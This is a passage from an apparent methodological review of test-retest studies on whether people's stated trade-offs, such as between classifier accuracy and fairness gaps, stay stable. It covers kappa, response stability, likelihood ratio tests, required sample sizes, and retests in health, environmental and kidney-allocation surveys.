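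The drop can also be calculated from the four answers each person gives to each pair. Each set of four answers scores 1 if the person chose one classifier twice in the first session and the other twice in the second, −½ if they contradicted themselves in both sessions, and 0 otherwise. The average score equals the drop. With 100 people and six pairs, the margin of error in the example would be about 2.3 points if answers to different pairs were independent. But a change in one person's weights can affect several pairs at once, so it is safer to resample whole people and see how much the average varies.

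The second session needs its own repetitions because the noise may change as well as the weights. Suppose people are less attentive in the second session, and within-session agreement falls from 85% to 75%. If they are equally sure about every pair and none of their favourites has changed, between-session agreement should be 79.6%. That is only 0.4 points below the average of the two within-session figures, but more than five points below the first, so a researcher who compared it with the first session alone might conclude that the weights had changed.

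Memory can also create a false drop in agreement between sessions. Suppose people's weights haven't changed, and fresh answers would agree 78% of the time both within and between sessions. If people copy their earlier answer on 32% of the pairs repeated within a session, agreement within that session rises to 85%, and the seven-point drop between sessions is due entirely to memory. If people remember their first-session answers during the second session, agreement between sessions rises instead, which can hide a real change.

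A third session helps to distinguish drifting weights from copying within sessions, provided that people forget their answers between sessions. If the weights drift steadily, agreement between the first and third sessions should be lower than between neighbouring sessions. If agreement is lower between sessions than within them because people copy their earlier answers within a session, agreement between sessions should be about the same whatever the delay. A mood that affects the answers throughout one session would also produce this pattern, so a drop that does not grow with time is weak evidence of lasting change.

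Keswani and colleagues showed each replicated pair twice per session, as did Boerstler and colleagues in their second study. But neither paper reports agreement within sessions separately from agreement between sessions, so readers cannot calculate how much lower agreement is between sessions.

### Kappa, response stability and model agreement

Many retests report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the agreement rate for chance:

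kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Mørkbak and Olsen found 78.7% agreement where chance would give about 45%, for a kappa of 0.62. With two options and chance agreement of 50%, the example's agreement rates of 85% and 78% give kappas of 0.70 and 0.56. On a widely used scale, the first is "substantial" and the second "moderate", but Liebe and colleagues point out that these categories are arbitrary.

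Kappa can be misleading because chance agreement depends on how much people agree with one another. Suppose everyone has the same fixed weights and a 95% chance of choosing C over A. Each person makes the same choice on the retest 90.5% of the time. Answers from two different people match equally often, so chance agreement is also 90.5% and kappa is zero. If half the people always chose C and the other half always chose A, weights would be just as stable, but kappa would be 1.

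Kappa also depends on how the options are labelled. If a researcher pools many such pairs and the popular classifier is called "option 1" in half of them, chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises from 0 to 0.81, even though the answers are the same. This is a practical problem for clear pairs. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' pairs, 99.2% of answers favoured the same patient, so chance agreement was about 98%.

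Response stability, the share of answers that match a person's more frequent answer, has a different flaw. It is biased upward because the researcher identifies that answer only after seeing the data. Someone who tosses a coin ten times usually won't get exactly five heads, and any imbalance counts as stability. The table gives the average score for three people with fixed choice probabilities.

| Times the pair appears | Coin-tosser (50%) | Mild preference (60%) | Stronger preference (80%) |
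|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 76% | 84% |
| 6 | 66% | 67% | 81% |
| 10 | 62% | 65% | 80% |

After ten answers, someone with a mild preference scores hardly higher than someone choosing at random. The bias is also larger with fewer answers. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' study completed three to five sessions, so they saw each replicated pair about six to ten times. Someone who chose at random and left after three sessions would seem more stable, on average, than someone who chose at random in all five.

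Response stability also does not depend on the order of the answers. Someone who chooses B in five sessions and then A in the next five scores 50%, the lowest possible value, and so does someone who alternates between A and B. The first person has probably changed their mind, while the second may be indifferent.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's answers. Even a perfectly consistent person's models would differ between sessions, because each is based on a limited set of answers. To measure this effect, the researchers generated artificial answers with a rule that ranked the patients' features and chose according to the highest-ranked feature on which the patients differed. Models from different sessions agreed on 88% to 90% of predictions when fitted to these artificial answers, and on 80% to 85% when fitted to real participants' answers. The researchers took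 the gap as evidence that participants changed how they decided. But the artificial answers contained no noise, so noise in the participants' answers could explain some or all of the gap. A fairer baseline would simulate each person with one set of weights and the amount of noise they showed within sessions.

### The likelihood ratio test

Agreement rates can show that choice probabilities changed, but not whether the weights or the scale caused the change. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, showed how to compare logit models when the scale may differ. Their test uses the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed answers. The log-likelihood is negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

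1. Fit a logit model to each session separately and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one model to both sessions, with the same weights in each, but let a single factor multiply all the weights in the second session. This factor is the relative scale.
3. Take the difference between the two log-likelihoods and double it. If only the scale differs between sessions, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of weights. A result above the 5% threshold means that a common set of weights does not fit both sessions.
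4. If common weights do fit, set the factor to 1, fit the model again and double the loss in log-likelihood. A result above 3.84 means that the scale has changed.

With enough data, the test would give these results for the person in the running example:

| Weights on accuracy and gap, session 1 | Session 2 | Common weights | Equal scale | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.20 | Not rejected | Not rejected | No sign of change |
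| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.10 | Not rejected | Rejected | Same trade-off ratio, noisier answers |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.10 | Rejected | Not tested | Different trade-off ratio |

The last row shows why the scale test has to come later. The person may care half as much about the gap as before, with the same noise, or twice as much about accuracy, with twice the noise. Both would produce weights of 0.10 and 0.10 in the second session, so the data cannot show whether the noise has changed. In both cases, the trade-off ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.

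In Liebe and colleagues' study, the separate models had log-likelihoods of −711.67 and −694.76, which add up to −1,406.43. The joint model with a free scale had −1,444.13. Twice the difference is 75.40, far above the threshold of 18.31 for ten degrees of freedom, so common weights did not fit. Liebe and colleagues took the estimated relative scale of 1.08 as a sign that people had learned to answer more consistently. However, letting the scale vary improved the log-likelihood by only 0.18, from −1,444.31. Twice that is 0.36, well below the threshold of 3.84, so the test gives no reason to think the noise changed.

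A result below the threshold does not prove that the weights are stable. Mørkbak and Olsen tested whether both the weights and the scale were equal and got a statistic of 16.50, below their threshold of 18.31. They concluded that preferences were stable, but they had only 25 participants. The estimated premium for red apples rose from 41 to 74 Danish kroner, and the margins of error were so wide that this difference was not significant. Researchers should report how large a change the data can rule out, as well as the outcome of the test.

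### How many answers it takes

Testing one person's weights takes far more answers than most surveys collect. In the simplest case there is a single metric, the two classifiers in every pair differ by one unit, and the amount of noise stays the same. Suppose the weight falls from 1 to 0.5. Each choice then provides 0.197 units of information in the first session and 0.235 in the second. With n choices per session, the standard error of the difference between the two estimated weights is

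√(1/(0.197n) + 1/(0.235n)) = √(9.34/n).

A change must be 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level. Halving the weight changes it by 0.5, and setting this equal to 2.8 × √(9.34/n) gives about 290 choices per session. Keswani and colleagues' participants took around 22 minutes to answer 60 questions, so at that pace each of the two sessions would take nearly two hours. With 20 choices per session, the chance of detecting the same change is only about 11%.

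If the classifiers in each pair differed by 2.8 units instead of one, about 100 choices per session would be enough. But to choose such pairs, the researcher would need to know the weights roughly in advance, and the calculation still assumes constant noise. With only one weight, a halved weight can't be distinguished from doubled noise. To test a trade-off ratio, the researcher has to estimate at least two weights, which usually takes more choices.

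Groups are much easier to test than individuals. If everyone had the same weight and it fell by the same amount, 15 people making 20 choices each would provide the 300 choices. If the size of the change varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, the test would need about 23 people. We can therefore learn something from most studies about a group's average weights, but very little about any one member's.

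Sorting people into stable and unstable types does not solve this problem. Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median of each stability measure, which puts about half of them in the "unstable" group even if nobody's weights have changed.

A group average can also stay the same while its members change. Suppose everyone has a weight of 0.10 on accuracy. Half the group's weight on the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the other half's rises from 0.10 to 0.20. In both sessions, half the people have an 80% chance of choosing C over A and half have a 60% chance, so C is chosen 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio test compares two sessions with the same mix of weights, so even a huge sample would not reveal that everyone had changed.

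Repeating a pair within each session can reveal that some people's weights changed, though not whose. On A against C, the average agreement within sessions would be 60%, and agreement between sessions would be 56%. Detecting this drop with 80% power takes about 750 sets of four answers, two from each session, for example from 125 people who each answer six pairs like this one. *An investigation of the stability of patients treatment preferences*, a study on skin cancer prevention, found stable weights at the group level although people's choices were only moderately consistent. Noise could explain this result, but so could individual weights changing in opposite directions.

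### Whether a different classifier wins

A developer who only needs to choose from a shortlist can check whether a change in the weights changes which classifier wins. Suppose the weight on the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10 on a retest while the weight on accuracy stays at 0.10, so the trade-off ratio falls from 2 to 1.

| Classifier | Utility in session 1 (ratio 2) | Utility in session 2 (ratio 1) |
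|---|---|---|
| A | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| B | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| C | 8.0 | 8.2 |

The ratio has crossed 1.2, the break-even point between A and B, so A now beats B. It is still above 0.6, the break-even point between A and C, so C beats A both times. A change in scale alone could not reverse either result.

The developer has to compare the break-even points with the ratio's margin of error. If the 95% interval in the second session runs from 0.8 to 1.5, C is still a better choice than A, but either A or B could be better than the other. The developer can check more directly by including the shortlisted classifiers among the replicated pairs and measuring how often people now prefer each one, which doesn't require a utility formula.

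Some reversals also matter more than others. At a ratio of 2, the person would lose 0.4 units of utility by choosing A instead of B, equivalent to four percentage points of accuracy. If the ratio then falls to 1, a developer who has already adopted B and keeps it loses only 0.1 units compared with A, or one percentage point of accuracy.

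## What retests have found

When people repeat a choice between two options after a few weeks or months, they usually pick the same one 70% to 87% of the time, and the group's average weights rarely change by a statistically significant amount. After a year or more, agreement tends to be lower and the weights sometimes change significantly. These results come from surveys on medicines, wind farms, apples and kidney transplants. No published study appears to have shown the same people the same pairs of classifiers twice and estimated their fairness weights each time.

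### Choice experiments on health and the environment

Liebe and colleagues found only three choice experiments before their own wind farm survey that had asked the same people the same questions again. All three were about health. Bryan and colleagues (2000) asked 585 British students about treatments for knee injuries. Ryan and colleagues (2006) asked older people about social care, and 47 of the original 357 answered a second time. Skjoldborg and colleagues (2009) interviewed Danish arthritis patients about their medication three times.

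Two later retests come from studies that value health states. Xie, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, interviewed 162 Chinese adults twice. Gamper, Holzner and colleagues, in *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, surveyed German and French people about quality of life with cancer. The kappas in both papers imply a chance agreement of 50%, which fits two options per choice. Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay for natural areas*, repeated an online environmental survey after a year.

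| Study | Subject and people retested | Delay | Options | Same choice | Did the average weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues | Knee treatment, most of 585 students | Same sitting; two weeks | 2 | 86%; 86% | No notable difference |
| Ryan and colleagues | Social care, 47 people aged 60 or over | 11 to 60 days | 2 | 82% | Not significantly |
| Skjoldborg and colleagues | Arthritis drugs, 145 and then 130 patients | Three interviews, four months | 2 | 76%, then 87% | Not significantly |
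| Xie and colleagues | Health states, 162 people | Two weeks | 2 | 76% | Similar ranking |
| Gamper and colleagues | Health states, 300 Germans and 305 French people | Four to six weeks | 2 | 80% and 71% | Similar utility estimates |
| Mørkbak and Olsen | Apples, 25 people, real payments | Two weeks | 3 | 79% | Not significantly |
| Brouwer and colleagues | Water pollution, 131 people in all three surveys | Six months; two years | 3 | 63%; 59% | Significantly after six months, not after two years |
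| Liebe and colleagues | Wind farms, 172 people | Eleven months | 3 | 59% | Yes, even allowing for scale |
| Schaafsma and colleagues | Natural areas | One year | – | 57% | Yes, and so did the scale |

### Two options against three

Agreement rates for two and three options are not comparable. Someone who answers at random will repeat their choice half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three. An extra option also gives a person with real preferences another way to change their answer. In the running example, the logit model predicts 68% agreement when the person chooses between classifiers A and C. With the same weights and noise, adding B to the same screen makes the probabilities 15% for A, 23% for B and 62% for C, and expected agreement falls to 46%.

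A breakdown of the wind-farm survey shows this. Option A cost nothing extra, while B and C restricted wind farms in return for a surcharge on electricity bills. People chose the same one of the three options on both occasions 59% of the time. But the published counts imply that they made the same decision about whether to pay 75% of the time. When they chose to pay on both occasions, they picked the same plan 68% of the time. Both figures are close to the lower end of the range for two options.

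The delays differ too. All the retests known to use two options took place within about four months, whereas most of those with three options took place after at least six. The exception is the apple survey, in which people made the same choice 79% of the time when asked again after two weeks. Mørkbak and Olsen gave each participant a 45-kroner voucher, drew one of the twelve questions at random, and made everyone buy the apples they had chosen in it. The real purchase, the short delay or the familiar product could each have raised agreement.

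Results can vary a good deal even with the same number of options and the same delay. Gamper and colleagues got 80% in Germany and 71% in France with the same questionnaire. The result of one retest is therefore a poor predictor for a survey on another subject.

### Whether the average weights lasted

Kessels (2023), in *Stability of stated preferences*, says that earlier retests mostly found similar results over time. That is a fair description of the average weights, but some of the studies were so small that they could have detected only large changes. Ryan and colleagues had 47 participants, and Mørkbak and Olsen had 25. In *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, the people who took the retest had answered the first survey more consistently than those who did not.

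Two of the studies repeated some questions within a sitting as well as after a delay, which helps to separate random variation in answers from changes in preference. Students in the study by Bryan and colleagues gave the same answer 86% of the time, both when four questions were repeated immediately and when twelve were repeated two weeks later, so there is no sign that their preferences changed over the two weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the later set included eight questions that had not been repeated on the first day.

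Brouwer and colleagues did find that agreement dropped over time. In their original survey, 250 people saw the first question again a few screens later, and 79.6% of them made the same choice. Among the 131 people who completed all three surveys, agreement on that question was 66% after six months and 64% after two years. Most of the drop therefore came in the first six months, whereas steady drift in the weights would have produced a more even decline. The pattern could come from people remembering their answer within the first survey, from moods that affect a whole session, or from an early change that then stopped.

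Their tests of the weights are inconclusive. Among those 131 people, the weights differed significantly between the original survey and the six-month retest (p = 0.026). But the same comparison for all 304 people who took that retest showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.98). Brouwer and colleagues ran five such comparisons. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of at least one p-value of 0.026 or lower.

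People's willingness to pay for cleaner water, which is a trade-off ratio with price as one of the two attributes, was less stable. Among the 131 people, the amount implied by their choices fell by 25% in six months and was still 15% below the original after two years. When the same survey asked people directly for the most they would pay, the average stayed about the same. Direct answers may be more stable because people remember a round figure or have a habitual one, so their stability doesn't make them more accurate.

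The two studies that found clear changes in the weights found few significant changes in what people would pay for single attributes. Liebe and colleagues compared eight amounts that people would pay for features of wind farms, and only one differed significantly. The value of moving turbines from 750 to 1,500 metres away from homes fell from €1.90 to €0.93 a month. Schaafsma and colleagues found that the amounts for single attributes differed only at the 10% significance level, but the amounts for whole policies could differ significantly, because a policy combines several attributes and small shifts in the same direction add up. Shifts in the weights on fairness metrics can add up in the same way when two classifiers differ on several metrics.

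The rise from 76% to 87% in Skjoldborg and colleagues' study is harder to interpret. The patients may have learned to make fewer random errors, remembered more of their answers, or settled on firmer preferences. Fifteen of them dropped out between the second and third interviews, and if they were the least consistent, agreement would have risen even if no individual patient had become more consistent.

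### Averages can hide different people

A group's agreement rate can be the same whether everyone wavers a little or a few people waver a lot. Bryan and colleagues' results are close to what we would expect if everyone wavered a little. If every student had an independent 86% chance of repeating each answer, 16% would repeat all twelve and 32% would repeat eleven. In the study, 22% repeated all twelve and 32% repeated eleven.

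The apple buyers varied much more in consistency, so their average agreement rate of 79% describes few of them. If all 25 had that rate, only one or two would have repeated all twelve answers, but seven did. Fourteen people repeated at least ten. Based on the totals, the other eleven must have repeated about seven of the twelve on average, or 58%, compared with about 45% by chance.

People also had little idea how consistent they were. The few who thought they had changed some answers repeated 83% of their answers, while those who thought they had changed none repeated 90%.

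Moolla, Schneider and Marten (2025) looked at individual weights directly in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*. They had 220 Germans rank nine aspects of health and wellbeing and score their importance from 0 to 100, then do it again two weeks later. Only 42% put the same aspect first both times. For five of the nine aspects, individuals' scores agreed poorly between sessions, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which compares lasting differences between people with changes within each person. But the group's average values were similar in both sessions.

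The survey also contained one simple choice, between the worst state of health on the scale and death. People repeated this choice fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64, although they were very inconsistent when placing the two on a numerical scale. This is one question on an extreme subject, but it fits the case for asking people to choose instead of asking them for numbers. A developer who wants a personal weight for each user also can't infer much from a stable average. In a group of 220, independent fluctuations in individual scores around the same values mostly cancel out, and so would lasting changes in opposite directions.

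### Trade-offs between equity and efficiency

The closest established subject to fairness metrics is the part of health economics in which researchers ask people to weigh total health against its distribution. In a typical question, one programme produces more years of healthy life overall, and another produces fewer but narrows the health gap between rich and poor. This resembles a choice between a more accurate classifier and one with a smaller gap in true positive rates.

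These surveys have rarely included a retest. Chechulina, Chu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 115 of them in *Validity, Reliability, and Framing Effects in Equity-Efficiency Trade-Off Studies*. Nine assessed reliability in any form, and only three of those checked whether people repeated their answers. One of the three used repeated choice tasks. Another repeated a question at the end of the questionnaire, and 81% of people gave the same answer. Only one had some participants return after a week, and their answers showed strong or excellent agreement. Several of the other reliability checks only measured whether answers to the items on an attitude scale were consistent with one another.

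Results from different surveys vary far more than a retest of any one survey would suggest. In UK studies, estimates of the weight given to a small health gain for people with poor lifetime health ranged from 1 to 166 times the weight given to the same gain for anyone else. Chechulina and colleagues attribute part of this range to differences between the studies. People could answer one questionnaire the same way every week and still appear to have quite different weights on another.

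### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two studies on kidney transplants come closer to the problem of fairness in another way, because participants made moral choices that affect other people and the researchers wanted to use the results to build decision software. In each of Boerstler and colleagues' sessions, participants made 60 choices, each between two fictional patients. The researchers intended three of the six repeated pairs to be clear and three to be contested.

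The first study described patients by the years of life they would gain, their child dependents, their drinking before diagnosis and their serious crimes. Its analysis included the 19 of 30 recruits who answered at least 300 questions. The second study kept years of life gained but replaced the other three features with elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Its analysis included 52 of 82 recruits. Participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so few seem to have misclicked.

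In the second study, response stability was almost perfect on the clear pairs and lower on the contested ones.

| Pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Clear 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Clear 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The second contested pair is the most informative. One patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain twenty years, could work twice as many hours afterwards, had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. The answers split almost evenly, 53% to 47%. If each participant had been equally likely to choose either patient, the average response stability over ten to twenty answers would have been about 60%. It was 86%, so most people had a definite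 preference and the even split came mainly from disagreement between them.

Stability varied widely between people. On each contested pair, at least 15 participants gave the same answer every time, while three or four split their answers about evenly. Only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs. Given this variation, a stability of 86% to 88% corresponds to about 80% agreement between any two of a person's answers to the same pair. That is similar to the agreement in the health surveys with two options, even though Boerstler and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that divide people. In the first study, stability was higher, at 90% to 95%, on the three pairs meant to be contested, but only one of them really was.

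These figures resemble earlier results on moral dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues cite Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who found that 8% to 20% of people changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few lives to save others.

### Close calls and noise

A person with a fixed utility and some noise should change their choice most often when two options are almost equally good. The kidney data fit this prediction. In a logit model, picking the favourite patient 99.4% of the time corresponds to a utility difference of about 5.1 between the patients, and picking the favourite 86% of the time to about 1.8. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated each participant's weights and calculated how far apart the two patients were under those weights. On the contested pairs, choices were more stable when this difference was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Mørkbak and Olsen found the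 same relationship for apples.

Inattention is a less likely explanation. In two of the three clear pairs, one patient was at least as good on every feature, assuming people favour longer waits, more working hours and less obesity. Participants departed from their usual answer on these pairs less than 1% of the time. If they had made careless slips at a constant rate, the contested pairs would have been just as stable. The number of features to compare doesn't explain the difference either, because the patients in the first clear pair differed on all five features, as did those in the contested pairs.

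Response times also suggest that the choices were close. On the second contested pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give an answer that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds to give other answers. They seem to have hesitated over the departures rather than rushed them.

However, changing weights would also reverse close calls first. If someone's weight on waiting time fluctuates, a much smaller change will reverse their choice between two patients of similar priority than will reverse a clear choice. The concentration of reversals in close calls is therefore good evidence against careless answering, but it cannot show whether the reversals come from noise or changing weights.

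### Comparing one session's model with another's

Boerstler and colleagues' comparison of models fitted to separate sessions doesn't show whether people's preferences changed or their choices were just noisy, either. With random forests, a flexible type of model that can capture non-linear rules, the models for two sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 89% for the artificial decision-maker that was always consistent. Noise alone could explain that gap.

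The artificial decision-maker in the second study also differed from the participants in that it compared waiting times first and used the other features only to break ties. Waiting time had four possible values, so it settled three quarters of the randomly generated pairs, and elderly dependents settled most of the rest. A model can learn such a rule quite easily from 60 answers. It is probably harder to learn how a person weighs five features against one another, so that person's session models might agree less even if the person were perfectly consistent.

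The fairer baseline is a simulated person with the participant's own weights and within-session noise. A researcher could build it by fitting a single logit model to all of the participant's sessions, adjusting the model's scale, and generating new answers from it.

A simpler method needs no assumption about how the noise is distributed. The researcher randomly assigns all of a person's answers, each with its pair of patients, to ten artificial sessions, so that each one mixes early and late answers. If the person's weights and noise were constant, the real sessions should agree with one another about as well as the artificial ones do. If the real sessions agree noticeably less, the person's way of deciding probably varied between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues could run this test on their existing data.

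Models of different participants agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs, only about six percentage points less than models of two sessions from the same person. The gap would probably be larger if both comparisons used equal amounts of data. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the within-person models used one session each and were therefore less precise.

### Four hundred people and four types

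Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment with eight features per patient. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Depending on the pair, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's more frequent choice, and answers were less stable for pairs with more trade-offs.

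The researchers also measured model stability, which is how well the models from a person's different sessions agreed, adjusted for chance. They split the participants at the median of each measure to form four types.

| Answers | Session models | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
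| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features and changed their relative importance |

Keswani and colleagues suggest different explanations for the types. People in the first two groups may have simplified their decisions because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. The third group may have had steady but complicated rules. People in the last group may have treated each case separately or answered more randomly, and they spent less time on each pair than the third group did.

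Noise could explain some of these results. When someone answers erratically, a model fitted to 60 answers will give some importance to features that the person ignores. People who answer erratically will therefore seem to use many features, and people whose answers become less noisy will seem to simplify their rules. For the last group, the researchers also report that the total change in feature importance rose over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But this total adds up the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall. It would rise even for someone with fixed weights, because the estimates vary from session to session.

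People who completed all five sessions rated the importance of each feature at the end. These ratings differed most from the importance estimated from their choices in the two groups with stable answers, though the differences between groups were only just significant. People in these two groups used few features but reported that more features mattered than they used.

### Prediction errors and the passage of time

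The instability made people's choices harder for software to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's choices and tested it on other choices by the same person. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was five percentage points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together.

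A model can make more errors predicting unstable people's choices even if their weights never changed. If one person picks their favourite 95% of the time and another 80% of the time, a model that knows both people's weights exactly will still mispredict 5% of the first person's choices and 20% of the second's, a 15-point difference due to noise alone.

Two results about time are better evidence of change. Agreement between the models from two sessions fell as the gap between the sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. If both weights and noise were constant, the models should agree equally well whether the sessions were two days apart or eight. The relationship is weak, with the length of the gap explaining only about 1% of the variation in the ranks, but with so many pairs of sessions it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

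Another possible explanation is that people answer with more noise in their first session because the task is new. Comparisons with that session would then show lower agreement, and they make up a larger share of the comparisons at longer gaps. In a series of five sessions, the first is part of one of the four comparisons between neighbouring sessions and of the only comparison across the full series. Unfamiliarity could therefore produce a negative correlation between gap length and agreement even if nobody's weights changed. Keswani and colleagues could check how much of the correlation remains by recalculating it without the first session.

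For people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session made more errors when predicting choices that were more questions away. The trend was significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, but not quite for the second (p = 0.06). Constant noise would raise the error rate but would not make it grow. Drifting weights could make it grow, but so could increasing noise, for example if people became bored. A researcher could distinguish the two by training a model on the last session and using it to predict the earlier ones. Errors should again increase with distance if the weights drifted, but should be lowest for the first session if people became noisier.

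Some participants' weights probably shifted within two weeks, but by amounts that were small compared with the noise in their answers. Neither study can show how many people's weights changed or by how much. Both studies tested members of the public with no stake in the decisions, and doctors or patients might be more or less consistent.

### The missing retest on classifiers

None of the surveys on fairness metrics described so far included a retest, and neither did the cancer study with ten volunteers. The retest closest in subject is *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*, which Vo, Woode and Chen presented at a health economics conference in May 2026. They surveyed members of the Australian public twice, six months apart, on the importance of 20 aspects of medical AI. In best-worst scaling, people pick the most and least important items from a list. Accuracy, privacy and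 avoiding harm were among the most important aspects both times, and Vo and colleagues report good reliability overall.

Their sample may make people's answers look more stable than they are, because they analysed only the 316 people who said their attitudes towards AI had not changed. The questions also named each aspect without giving an amount. A weight on a fairness metric has to express how many points of accuracy someone would give up to narrow a gap between two groups, and a person can consistently rank accuracy above public involvement without having a settled view on that.

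## Preferences that form or shift while people choose

A retest compares a person's weights at two moments and assumes that the person already had weights at the first, which is doubtful for fairness metrics. Most people first encounter a gap in true positive rates in the survey itself, and they may work out how much it matters to them only as they answer. The wording, the order of the questions and the first example could then all affect their weights, and a retest with the same questionnaire might not reveal these effects.

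### Construction and discovery

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often build a preference when asked for one instead of recalling one they already hold. He draws on the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe people as adapting how they decide to suit the task. When a choice is complex or unfamiliar, a person may start from a number in the question and adjust it, rely on the most important feature, or ignore small differences.

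The main evidence is that people can rank the same options in opposite orders depending on how they are asked. At a Las Vegas casino, researchers offered gamblers a bet with a high chance of a modest win and another with a low chance of a large win. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher selling price on the riskier one. In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

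Slovic argues that people who have to choose look for a reason, and the most important feature provides one, whereas people who fill in a number have to think about amounts. People may therefore give more weight to the metric they consider most important when they choose between pairs of classifiers than when they state how much accuracy they would give up. This could also explain why choices produced more widely spread weights for glucose monitors than direct ratings did.

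The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis. As *Constructed preference stability* (Brouwer, 2012) describes it, people may be unclear about what they want in an unfamiliar market, but they already have stable values and discover them through repetition. Some experiments fit this view. Slovic reports that reversals like those in the casino disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people could also learn to be consistent under such penalties without discovering values they already had.

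| | Fixed weights, constant noise | Discovered preferences | Constructed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late choices | Equally consistent | Early choices are erratic, later ones settle | Early choices follow cues in the questions, later ones follow the early ones |
| Two groups with different opening examples | Same weights throughout | Weights differ at first, then converge | Weights may stay apart |
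| Retest | Matches early and late answers equally well | Matches late answers better | Matches if people remember their rule or see the same cues, but may not match under new wording |

Suppose practice halves the noise in a person's choices by the end of the first session, and the noise stays low at the retest. With the running example's weights, the person chooses classifier C over A 80% of the time at first and 94% later. Early answers should then match the retest answers 77% of the time, and late answers should match them 89% of the time.

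A constructed preference could produce the same pattern. Someone might invent a rule halfway through the first session, remember it and apply it again at the retest. Comparing early and late answers therefore can't distinguish between the two views. Giving randomly chosen groups different starting points and checking whether their weights converge is more informative.

### Does practice steady people's choices?

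In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tested how different kinds of practice affect later choices. They had 84 students get used to unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. One group only read descriptions, and a second also heard the noises. A third chose between pairs in which one noise was plainly better, and a fourth chose between pairs with real trade-offs. After this practice, all the students made 45 choices among ten new noises and then rated them. A choice that contradicted these ratings counted as a violation.

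Violations became significantly less common over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had practised on real trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that the hard practice choices had already made that group's preferences more stable. The evidence for this is weak because the total number of violations did not differ significantly between the groups they compared. The groups differed much more clearly in confidence. Students who had practised on easy pairs felt surer of their later choices than those who had practised on hard ones, although they were no more consistent. If the same holds for classifiers, a survey that opens with dominated pairs could make people confident in weights they haven't yet thought about.

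In another of their experiments, 39 students chose 12 times among three microwave ovens and then rated them all. They contradicted their final ratings in 60% of choices in the first half and 49% in the second. They also answered faster and became more certain about how much price, capacity and power mattered. Someone picking at random among three ovens would contradict the ratings about two thirds of the time, so the early choices were little better than random by this measure.

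A second problem with counting violations is that the ratings always come last. If a student's weights drifted throughout the session and never settled, the later choices would still match the ratings better because less time separated them. Hoeffler and Ariely recognise that a person may either settle on a trade-off or acquire a new taste, as people do for bitter beer. A retest some weeks later would help distinguish the two, since a settled trade-off should not change.

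Brouwer did include a retest. He asked Dutch households whether they would pay a given amount of extra tax each year to protect parts of the North Sea. One group answered about one amount and another about two. Two weeks later, he repeated the questions by telephone.

| Group and questions used | People | First survey | Retest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One amount | 89 | €187 | €163 | −12.7% |
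| Two amounts, first answer only | 181 | €142 | €137 | −3.2% |
| Two amounts, both answers | 177 | €109 | €108 | −1.6% |

Brouwer concluded that the extra question made preferences more stable, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The first two rows already differed by €45 in the original survey, when both groups had answered the same kind of question and the follow-up could not yet have had any effect. With that much random variation, the difference between a fall of 12.7% and one of 3.2% could easily be chance. Memory may also have made answers more stable, since only 10% of the group with two amounts could not remember their answer to the first.

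### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

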